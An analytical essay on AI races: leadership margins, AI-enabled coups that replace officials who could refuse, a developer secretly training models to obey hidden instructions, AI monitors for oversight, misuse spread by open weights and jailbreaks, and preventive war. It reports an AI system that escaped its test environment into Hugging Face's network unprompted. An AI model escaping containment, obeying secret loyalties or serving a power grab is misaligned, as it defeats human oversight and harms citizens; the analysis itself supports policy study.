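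A new leading model doesn't always mean a new leading company. Going by Epoch AI's published scores and release dates, seven models took first place between August 2025 and June 2026, and OpenAI made six of them. The other, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, led for 23 days in November and December 2025, and then OpenAI's models led for more than six months. The margins were often tiny. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00 against 161.29 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Several companies were therefore very close, but the seven-week figure understates how long one of them could stay ahead.

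Among states, the United States has kept the lead. Epoch AI found that American developers had made every model at the frontier since 2023, while Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four. The gap was about the same in spring 2026. Qwen3.7-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba released that May, scored slightly lower than Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier. As the table above shows, a seven-month lead equals 11.7 years of research at the normal pace if research runs 20 times faster.

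Open-weight models are a better reason to expect power to disperse. Epoch AI found that the best of them had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. A rival state or a political opposition can run these models on its own computers. But developers can stop publishing their models at any time, and a government that believed its lead was decisive would have a strong reason to make them stop.

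There are other reasons to doubt that the pattern would survive an intelligence explosion. A developer whose newest system made its research 20 times faster might gain more by keeping the system than by selling it, so a public index might not show the largest lead in the history of AI. Developers have probably kept pace partly by reading each other's papers, hiring each other's staff and studying each other's products. They would learn much less from a closed laboratory in which AI systems made the discoveries. And if research moved 20 times faster, a seven-week lag would amount to 32 months of ordinary progress.

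The data are evidence that AI can speed up AI research without giving the leader a growing lead. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress to the company's use of its own AI, but Anthropic had not pulled ahead of OpenAI on the index by June 2026. Either the modest speed-ups of that period were too small to create a growing lead, or rivals benefited just as much. We can infer little from this about a 20-fold speed-up, but it suggests that several competitors are close together at the start of the path to one.

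### Replacing people who could refuse

The people who control a leading AI system could also use it against their fellow citizens, and they wouldn't need to be ahead of any foreign state to do so.

Rulers who give illegal orders need other people to carry them out. Clerks must draw up lists, technicians must keep networks running and police must make arrests, and any of them may refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. If an order needs 20 officials and each independently has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is only about 12%. If obedient AI systems do the work of 15, the chance rises to about 59%, and if they do the work of all 20, no official is left to refuse. Real officials don't decide independently, because one refusal can encourage others. A ruler can also dismiss people who refuse, though finding replacements takes time and attracts attention.

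Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, worries that if a government told AI tax inspectors to go after its political opponents, they would not leak the instruction, blow the whistle or resign. Tax audits require no soldiers or robots, so a government could abuse its power this way long before machines could replace an army.

A takeover might begin with a government giving clerical, intelligence and security work to AI systems because they are cheaper and faster than people. Most of the officials who used to do the work leave. Years later, a president who has lost an election claims it was fraudulent and instructs the systems to identify protest organisers, freeze their bank accounts and lock election officials out of government networks. A court rules that the instructions are illegal, but it has no police of its own, and the systems that would have to enforce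 its ruling take their orders from the president's office.

Coups could also start in the armed forces. A general with enough autonomous drones to hold the capital doesn't need soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Until an army has such weapons in large numbers, though, the general still has to persuade soldiers to join the coup.

The head of an AI company could seek power less visibly, by having the company train a model to follow customers' instructions except when they conflicted with the head's own secret instructions. The company could then sell the model to ministries and the army, which would wrongly believe they controlled it. Free alignment doesn't rule this out, because the model does exactly what its developer intends. If AI had also replaced most of the company's engineers, few people would be able to find the secret instructions.

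Katzke and Futerman argue that controlling superintelligence would give a company, a project leader or a part of the security establishment a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, making a successful coup far more likely. This conclusion doesn't follow from the military advantage alone. American presidents have commanded nuclear weapons since 1945 but haven't been able to use them to overrule Congress, because a bomb can't collect taxes, watch journalists or run a ministry. AI could do all of these things. The danger of a takeover at home therefore depends less on how far the country is ahead of its rivals than on how much of the government's ordinary work AI does.

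Power of this kind might also be unusually hard to end. Dictators depend on generals and party officials, who may turn against them. A ruler could rely instead on obedient AI systems, which have no ambitions of their own and can watch the people who do. When the ruler dies, a struggle over who commands the systems next could still end the regime, but the ruler can tell the systems in advance whom to obey.

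### Would systems that obey the law prevent a coup?

Better alignment doesn't block any of these routes, because the systems already do what the person controlling them intends. A system that refused unlawful instructions might block them. Katzke and Futerman compare such a system to a soldier, whom we want to refuse illegal orders. They argue that superintelligence would need to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions.

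If alignment is free, it is easy to build a system that puts the law first or one that puts the president first, and anyone who can retrain the first kind can easily turn it into the second. A law-abiding system therefore constrains the president only if the president can't change it alone. A constitution might, for example, require a court and a large majority of the legislature to approve any change to the systems that run the police. Those institutions would then share control, and free alignment would ensure that the systems respected the arrangement.

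Barak thinks that relying on a model's character to prevent a power grab is doomed to fail. A model's character, on this view, should be one of ordinary decency, not heroism. Barak believes that Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance were good for civil liberties in the United States, but doesn't want an AI that would leak classified information on its own judgement. AI systems also usually have too little information about the situation to make that judgement. A human official can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour, whereas a system in a classified facility has only what its operators give it. Armed forces will also want systems that behave predictably in wartime, so they will press for models that refuse less.

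The objection to an AI Snowden applies much more strongly to leaking than to refusing. A system that refuses to freeze a bank account without a valid court order takes no initiative, and a bank clerk would be expected to refuse too. The problem of missing information is harder to avoid. A ruler could divide an illegal plan into tasks that each look lawful, with one system compiling addresses, another booking vehicles and a third drafting detention forms. Or the ruler could show the systems a forged court order. A rule against illegal instructions would make a coup harder, but somebody outside the ruler's office would still have to see the whole plan.

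Barak therefore puts more weight on oversight, and suggests using AI for it. An AI monitor could read every document in a ministry, so officials couldn't hide wrongdoing among too many documents for people to read. Overseers could erase the monitor's memory afterwards, which might make it safe to show it secrets that no human inspector would be allowed to see. Barak also wants legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI models, and notes that legislatures and courts have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI.

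Free alignment makes this remedy more reliable, since the overseers could trust their monitors, but it doesn't give them the power to act on what they learn. If a monitor reports an illegal order to a legislative committee, the committee needs police or soldiers who will obey it. Oversight is most useful before AI has replaced these people, because a warning then reaches officials who can still refuse illegal orders.

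Laws can also be bad. Under a constitution that gives one party all the power, law-abiding AI would protect that party. An elected ruler who controls the legislature may be able to change the law before giving the orders. Legal limits are most useful in countries where independent courts and competitive elections still work, and they have to be in place before a would-be ruler controls the AI systems.

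### What racing adds

Power can become concentrated without a race, but racing makes this more likely in several ways, most of them connected with secrecy.

A state that fears theft will guard its leading project closely. Katzke and Futerman mention air gaps, which cut computers off from outside networks, and intense surveillance of staff, and they expect such measures to centralise development heavily. Fewer people then know what the systems can do and whom they obey. Rules that keep a model's design from foreign spies also keep it from most legislators, and insiders who talk about the systems can lose their jobs or go to prison.

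Haste weakens oversight further, as Katzke and Futerman argue. A government in a hurry might wait until after victory to set rules on who can give the AI instructions. By then the people who controlled it would be much harder to overrule. The argument that rules help the rival could also be an excuse for blocking investigations.

An ambitious official also has far more to gain by seizing control of a system that might dominate the world than one that is no better than everyone else's. Free alignment increases the temptation, because the official no longer has to fear that the system will take power for itself.

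Not every race has these effects. When companies compete to sell similar models to the public, no single owner has exclusive access, and the opponents of a would-be dictator can buy nearly the same AI. Partly for this reason, Barak opposes measures that reduce competition among model providers. A race between states tends to concentrate power if governments respond by combining their companies' computers and staff in one national project. Merging rival projects to end a race could do the same. The Manhattan Project shows that a democracy can survive a secret project of this kind, but atomic bombs were of little use for governing the country's own citizens.

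Katzke and Futerman think these dangers undermine the most common American argument for racing, that democracy must not lose to Chinese authoritarianism. They agree that a world dominated by a democratic United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, but they doubt that the United States would stay democratic. Republics have worked by limiting their rulers' power, and Katzke and Futerman suspect that superintelligence would give its controllers too much power for any limit to hold. The best outcome might then be an enlightened despot rather than the democracy that supporters of racing say they are defending.

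The argument is strongest against people who expect AI to bring overwhelming military superiority, because it relies on that assumption, which supporters of racing also make. Someone who expects a smaller advantage can believe that both foreign domination and a coup at home are unlikely. Even for those who accept the argument, the two risks still have to be compared. If racing reduced the chance of Chinese domination from 20% to 10%, a person who considered domination and dictatorship at home equally bad would race if doing so raised the chance of dictatorship from 2% to 5%, but not if it raised it to 15%. No one has measured either effect, and supporters of racing usually discuss only the lower risk of Chinese domination.

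A dictatorship in the winning state could also be harder to escape than earlier ones. Exiles from past dictatorships could often publish, raise money and organise from abroad, and foreign governments could pressure the regime. If the winner's lead let it dominate other states, it could order them to hand over its exiles.

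## Does racing put dangerous capabilities in more hands?

When companies compete to sell similar models, a dictator's opponents can buy nearly the same AI as the government, but so can criminals and terrorists. Free alignment doesn't rule out their using it for mass attacks. Suppose each group with access to a dangerous capability has a 1-in-1,000 chance of using it for a mass attack in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year is about 0.3% if three groups have access and about 63% if a thousand do.

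### How competition spreads a capability

Racing can bring more developers to the frontier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, and that Google was closer to the top than it had been since February. Each company decides who can use its models and for what, so a dangerous capability becomes available as soon as one of them is careless. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of keeping a capability restricted for a year, the chance that all of them do is 73% with three developers and 53% with six.

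Developers also compete for users, who prefer models that refuse less. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) points out that companies can charge more for a model that serves its users better, even if this weakens safeguards against misuse. When OpenAI tightened the limits on GPT-6.2's help with cybersecurity, it gave competitors a chance to win over the customers it turned away. Companies also have some incentive to be strict, since a scandal can damage their reputation or lead to regulation.

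A developer that is behind can also give its model away. Few customers will pay full price for the second-best model, but many will download a free one that they can adapt and run privately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible. The developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards. AISI also lists benefits, including safety research that requires access to a model's parameters, so developers would publish some models even without a race.

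The effect of racing on theft is less clear. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the NSA, the CIA, Google and Microsoft have all had severe security breaches despite spending heavily on security. A company in a hurry may neglect security because precautions slow its researchers down, but fear of rivals also gives it a reason to spend more on security.

Haste can also lead developers to shorten the tests they run before release. Free alignment makes some of these tests unnecessary, such as checks for whether a model deceives its operators. But developers would still have to find out what an obedient model could help a malicious person do. If they skip this step, the model may be on sale before anyone realises it needs restrictions.

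### What would happen without a race?

Capabilities become cheaper even when nobody is racing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on difficult tests falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It attributes this to economic forces, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. Competition can lower prices by reducing profit margins, so falling prices are a poor measure of technical progress.

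Training costs are a better guide. Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less computing power each year to train a model to the same level of capability. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report that leading models cost roughly $100 million to train. At Epoch AI's rate, a criminal group with $1 million to spend could afford to train an equally capable model after about 31 months. If a competing developer published such a model after six months, the group would have it 25 months sooner, without training anything.

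Racing therefore causes harm mostly by making capabilities available sooner, since most of them would spread eventually. The 25-month figure is only a rough illustration. A criminal group would also need data, skilled staff and methods that leading companies keep secret, so without open release it might have to wait much longer than 31 months. Racing probably causes some of the sixfold annual improvement, but some developers would publish their models even without a race. Racing is also hard to separate from ordinary competition. A company may publish a model to attract customers, with no interest in reaching AGI first, and the model would spread just as far.

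### Time to prepare defences

In the months before a capability spreads, people can prepare for its misuse. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this interval an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that governments should make the most of these buffers instead of trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands indefinitely.

The argument depends on the difference between the most advanced models and models at a fixed level of capability. Governments can track the most advanced models because training one takes a huge computing cluster. But a terrorist only needs a model good enough for the attack, and such models become cheaper every year. Toner imagines that nuclear weapons required less and less uranium. Governments would eventually have to watch everyone who owned a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces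 of uranium. Permanent control of AI would become similarly invasive and would still fail.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also accepts that AI can be misused but stresses how much it would take to stop AI from spreading. Nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

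Toner suggests using the buffer to screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop vaccines, stockpile protective equipment and help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security. These are only illustrations, as Toner is not an expert in infrastructure security or biosecurity. Most of these measures would also help against attacks that don't involve AI, and they are examples of adaptation as Bernardi and colleagues define it.

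A buffer begins when people recognise a danger, which may be some time after the capability first appears. Suppose a model gains a dangerous capability in January, its developer's tests reveal this in March, and a competitor releases an open-weight model with the same capability in July. Defenders then have four months. If the developer rushes its tests and nobody notices the capability until May, and the competitor brings its release forward to June, defenders have one month. Racing can shorten the buffer at both ends. Toner favours lengthening it at both ends, by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and delaying open releases.

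Toner applies this argument only to misuse, and is much less confident that people could adapt to AI systems that might take control. Free alignment removes the danger of AI takeover but leaves misuse, which Toner thinks adaptation can address. But Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if AI advanced so quickly that several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

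### How long is the buffer?

Researchers usually estimate the buffer from how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Epoch AI's average of four months covers January to May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as caught up if there is at least a 5% chance that it is the better one. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the average lag rose to six months.

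The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers focus on raising their public scores. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI also can't include models without enough public results, and leading companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves.

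An average across many skills may be a poor measure of a particular danger, so measurements of hacking ability are more useful here. AISI compared models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the main simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. Barry finds a similar lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

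| Measurement | Date | What it covers | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Simulated attacks on networks | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Combined cybersecurity score | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so by its own measure the gap narrowed. Barry's result comes from a different test, so it doesn't show that the gap has since widened. AISI also warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will soon match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. In a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, outperformed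 GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

AISI's simulated networks are easier targets than well-protected real ones because nobody is defending them. Its testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, whereas a determined attacker would.

The lag is only an approximate measure of the buffer. The buffer is shorter if someone misuses a closed model before any open-weight model matches it, and longer for a group that can't afford the computers to run a large open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within about a year. Some larger models are already cheap to run. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, an attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's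 Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model was less capable.

The buffer can also shrink when open-weight models get no closer to the frontier in capability. They were on average eight points behind on Epoch AI's index. If that gap held while racing made the whole field improve twice as fast, open-weight models would match each new frontier capability in half as many months. Defenders would have half as long to prepare, though AI might also speed up their work.

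### Does alignment make misuse easier?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many methods of aligning AI increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They point out that such misuse would be extremely hard without any alignment, because nobody could get the system to follow a plan.

Their argument is based on how alignment methods work in practice. They reject a simpler version, which says that alignment leads to misuse by definition because an aligned system does whatever its operator wants. A system can also be aligned with a larger group, and if it served the interests of every being that matters morally, nobody would be left out for it to harm.

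Developers typically make a model helpful, honest and harmless by having people compare its answers and training it to give the kind they prefer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to a malicious person, and only harmlessness prevents it from helping. The same method works for other goals, so someone with enough access to the model can train it to be helpful without being harmless. The developers of constitutional AI, a variant in which an AI provides the feedback, acknowledged that their method also makes it easier to train harmful systems.

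How much a malicious person can do with a system also depends on how long it stays aligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call alignment static if a system's goals match the current goals of the people it serves, and dynamic if they keep matching as those people's goals change. A malicious person can misuse a dynamically aligned system for long, complicated plans, whereas a statically aligned one may stop cooperating halfway through. Free alignment is dynamic because the system always does what the people in charge intend, so whoever is in charge can use it for such plans.

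How dangerous this is depends on whom the system obeys. It might obey its user, follow its developer's rules or act on ethical values of its own. These differ when a user asks for help with a serious crime:

| Situation | Model that obeys its user | Model that follows its developer's rules | Model with ethical values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer forbids such help | Helps | Refuses | Refuses |
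| The developer allows such help | Helps | Helps | Refuses |
| Someone obtains the model and retrains it to help | Helps | Helps | Helps |

Free alignment makes a model obey whoever is in charge of it, so a model that a company runs on its own computers follows the company's rules. This reduces misuse by users who get models to answer requests that developers trained them to refuse. Users often succeed at this today, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that no company has yet managed to prevent it. Each such answer is a failure of alignment, because the model isn't doing what those in charge of it intend, so with free alignment the refusals would hold. A user could still hide the purpose of a request, and a company that wanted more customers could still set lax rules.

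For a downloaded or stolen model, the effect is the opposite, because the new owner can retrain it without reducing its performance. Even a model with excellent values therefore offers no lasting protection. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that a highly capable system might be able to resist misuse, but free alignment, as defined here, rules out a system that resists its owner.

Whether free alignment increases misuse overall depends on how many people hold copies of capable models. Misuse by the public would probably fall if a few careful companies controlled every capable model, and would probably rise if people could download powerful ones. The rise might be small at first, because today's open-weight models already obey fairly well. AISI's tests, for example, met little resistance from these models' safeguards. More reliable obedience would matter most in long operations, where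 a single mistake can ruin the plan.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative because it covers only a few methods in a young, fast-changing field. They also see promise in robustness research, which is meant to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile input. This research seems less likely to help criminals because it isn't meant to give the model new goals.

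### What AI has helped people do so far

The evidence that AI helps people do serious harm is stronger for hacking than for biology. In biology, models do very well on tests of knowledge. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says they outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and solving laboratory problems. It is less clear whether they can make a novice competent in the laboratory.

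Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. The main outcome was completing a series of laboratory tasks, which 5.2% of those with AI did, compared with 6.6% of those without it. If the groups were about the same size, that is four people compared with five.

The trial found no sign that AI made novices much more dangerous, but so few participants succeeded that it could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the number who succeeded from five to ten, the difference could plausibly have been due to chance. The trial also can't show what newer models would do, or how much AI would help people who already had laboratory training.

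Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two earlier studies that found no significant difference between attack plans made with a language model and plans made with only the internet. They suggest that most people who would want biological weapons lack the necessary skills and equipment. While this remains true, giving more people access to AI adds less to the danger than test scores suggest. Wider access would matter more if robots could do the laboratory work, or if the people who gained it already had a laboratory.

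CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts and reported them, which it could do because the models run on systems it oversees. The developer of an open-weight model would probably never have found out about such use. The disclosure is evidence of dangerous use, but it doesn't establish that anyone came closer to having a weapon.

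In November 2025 Anthropic reported a cyber espionage campaign that *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, describes as the first large-scale one conducted almost entirely by AI. The paper also mentions reports from August 2026 that suspected Chinese state actors had used autonomous systems against several government organisations in another Asian country. In both cases, people apparently chose the targets and the AI did much of the work, so free alignment wouldn't have prevented either.

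Booz Allen groups these cases with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that attack, an AI system broke out of its test environment and into the company's network without being told to. Free alignment would have prevented this, so an estimate of AI's hacking danger that counts all three cases would overstate the danger that remains when alignment is free.

It is harder to tell how much open-weight models have added. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical software vulnerabilities disclosed in October 2026 as the moment AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But a disclosed vulnerability isn't an attack, and Lambert thinks the strain on the people repairing the damage may be a sign that the system is working.

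### Does wide access help defenders too?

Supporters of open release reply that defenders need good models as much as attackers do. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made this argument in a letter to policymakers in July 2026, CBS News reports. Hugging Face's experience supports this argument. While the company was investigating the attack, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

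Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), argue that when attackers and defenders both invest more in their capabilities, the extra investment can help attackers more at first but defenders more beyond some point.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a program has 20 exploitable flaws. Attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability q, independently, and defenders immediately repair every flaw they find. Attackers can use only the flaws they find and defenders miss, an average of 20q(1 − q).

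| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 0.2 |

If AI raises both sides' chance of finding each flaw from 10% to 99%, defenders end up much safer, but partway through, attackers have nearly three times as many flaws to use as at the start. A head start for defenders reduces this danger. If defenders have reached 90% when attackers reach 50%, attackers can use only one flaw on average, instead of the five they could use if both sides were at 50%.

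Companies have tried to give defenders this kind of head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave 13 large American firms early access to Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding software flaws. These firms then disclosed about 120% more flaws than a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms would predict, according to a paper summarised in a post in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain was about 40%. Because Anthropic chose the firms, they might have improved faster even without the model. A count of disclosed flaws also doesn't show how many attacks were prevented.

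Repairs also take time to reach users. If defenders in the example find 99% of the flaws but leave a fifth of those unrepaired, attackers can use about four flaws instead of 0.2. Epoch AI reports a test in which GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in six releases of the Firefox browser after the browser's developers had fixed them but before users had received the update, for about $1,000 per release. Large technology companies can often update their systems quickly, but a small hospital may depend on old equipment that nobody maintains.

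Early access for 13 companies does little for a hospital unless it uses their software and installs the updates. Wide access would let the hospital's own staff or a cheap contractor look for weaknesses, but attackers would get the same model on the same day. It is probably best to give defenders access first, then smaller organisations, and to publish the model only after most repairs are in place. Competition makes this sequence hard to keep, because a company that waits may lose users to one that publishes immediately.

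Defence is harder in biology than in software, because protecting people takes longer than updating computers. AI might design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions. If a model enabled novices to make a dangerous virus, giving the same model to every doctor wouldn't offset the danger. Protective equipment, disease monitoring and controls on laboratory materials could help, but only if they were in place before the model spread.

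## Could a race between states lead to war?

A state may go to war because a rival is about to have much better AI than it has. This is the motive for preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later.

### Why a declining state might attack

War is destructive, so two governments could do better by agreeing on the division that a war would probably produce, without fighting. In 1995 James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to agree. One of his answers was that a state that is growing stronger can't make a believable promise, because its rival knows it will be able to demand more later. Robert Powell developed this argument in 2006, stressing large and rapid shifts in power.

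In a simple version, two states divide a pie worth 1 every year, which stands for territory, trade and influence. If they fight, the winner gets the whole pie every year from then on. The declining state would win with probability q this year but only q − Δ from next year, when its rival's AI will be better. Fighting costs it c. It values a payoff next year at δ times the same payoff now, so the whole pie every year is worth 1/(1 − δ). Fighting now is therefore worth

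q/(1 − δ) − c.

If the state waits, the most it can get this year is the whole pie. From next year, its rival only has to offer it as much as it would expect from a war at the worse odds. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ[(q − Δ)/(1 − δ) − c].

Fighting is better than waiting if

δΔ/(1 − δ) > 1 − q + (1 − δ)c.

The left side is what the state loses because its odds get worse. The right side is the most its rival can do to compensate it this year, plus what it saves by postponing the cost of a war. With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the results are:

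| Fall in the chance of winning (Δ) | Cost of war (c) | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.6 | Peace |
| 0.4 | 1 | 3.6 | 0.6 | War |
| 0.4 | 50 | 3.6 | 5.5 | Peace |

The condition has no term for misalignment. Free alignment could even increase Δ, because weapons sure to follow orders are more threatening than weapons that might not. But it also removes a different motive for attack, stopping a rival from building a system that nobody could control.

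The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war falls by 0.4 in total. If it falls by 0.05 a year for eight years, the state never fights, because each year its rival can offer enough to make waiting worthwhile. If it falls by 0.08 a year for five years, the state fights at once. With these numbers, peace requires the shift to take at least six years. Racing therefore makes war more likely if it speeds up a shift in power, but if it keeps the rivals level, there is no shift to prevent by fighting.

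### Nuclear weapons and limited attacks

The last row of the table represents nuclear war, which is destructive enough to deter the state from attacking. The condition understates this deterrent because, at c = 50, it assumes that the rival could later force the state to accept something almost as bad as a nuclear war. If the worst outcome is losing the whole pie, waiting is worth at least 1, while fighting is worth −45.

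But a preventive attack might be much smaller. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, believing it could keep the war limited. The state it attacked would also want to avoid a full nuclear exchange, so massive retaliation wouldn't be certain.

Suppose the state loses 1 from attacking if the war stays limited and 50 if it escalates. If Δ is 0.4 and the attack has a 50% chance of success, the state attacks when it thinks the chance of escalation is below about 6%. Even if escalation were impossible, it wouldn't attack with less than a 20% chance of success.

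A government that feared for its country's survival would take greater risks. If waiting made domination certain, and domination did as much harm each year as the whole pie would do good, the government would accept up to a 14% chance of escalation. If domination were five times as harmful, that limit would rise to 47%. Both figures assume that losing the war would lead to the same domination.

The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. But they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and they doubt that cyberattacks could destroy a rival's AI programme.

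### Do governments expect such a shift?

In the model, the risk of preventive war depends on the shift in power that the declining state expects. Rendall and colleagues suggest that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. This makes a preventive war less likely, at least until something changes their minds.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out variables that affect the risk of such an attack. It considers states that attack to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves or to deny them to a rival. In the newsletter Import AI (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises the answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments,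 because keeping policymakers ignorant seems reckless, but convincing them that AI will transform the balance of power might give them a reason to attack.

RAND has run exercises in which people advise the US government on how to respond to a new AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first state to build it recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. An aggressive response need not be an attack, and participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of their advice, but the result supports the view that beliefs about AI affect how much risk people will take.

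Karl Mueller argues in a collection on AGI and security, published by RAND and Perry World House, that even a government that expects a large shift in power may have better options than war. China might let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work and try to put it to better use. Destroying American laboratories would then be counterproductive, because China would want to spy on them. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. Free alignment wouldn't remove this doubt, because the AGI would obey the company.

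Mueller doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb it. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. In the bargaining model, peace is plausible if power shifts as slowly as Mueller expects, but a shift as fast as Brundage thinks possible leads to war.

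### Fear for nuclear forces

AI could also lead to war by making states fear losing the weapons they would use to retaliate. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani treat it as an open question whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Fearon, writing for RAND, is much more confident that deterrence would survive.

AI could make a country far richer and its army far better without enabling it to conquer a nuclear power. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion.

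As countermeasures, Fearon suggests that nuclear powers could build decoys, disconnect command systems from outside networks, or keep missile submarines in large lakes where enemy vessels can't follow. They could also smuggle small bombs into the cities of a rival that built a perfect missile shield. Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences can't stop, apparently partly in response to American work on them.

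These responses are dangerous in themselves. A smuggled bomb could explode by accident, and a missile that accepts no messages after launch can't be recalled. Fearon acknowledges that an arms race to restore deterrence would carry risks. He considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

Better weapons could make such a crisis more dangerous, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state suffers 100 units of damage if its rival strikes first, and 60 if it strikes first, because some of the rival's weapons survive. If neither strikes, it suffers none. Striking first reduces its expected damage if the chance of a rival strike is above 60%. If AI helps it find more of the rival's weapons, so that it suffers only 20 units when it strikes first, that threshold falls to 20%. The rival can make the same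 calculation, which gives each side more reason to fear the other.

Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear could have this effect. Fearon's countermeasures therefore have to work and also convince governments that they work. A secret countermeasure may protect a country's weapons without reassuring its leaders' nervous advisers, and it won't discourage a rival that doesn't know about it.

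### Less time to decide

Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time in a crisis. Some states might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, but other nuclear powers may not accept this limit. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, called the "dead hand", to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Weaker states that are losing ground might want a similar system.

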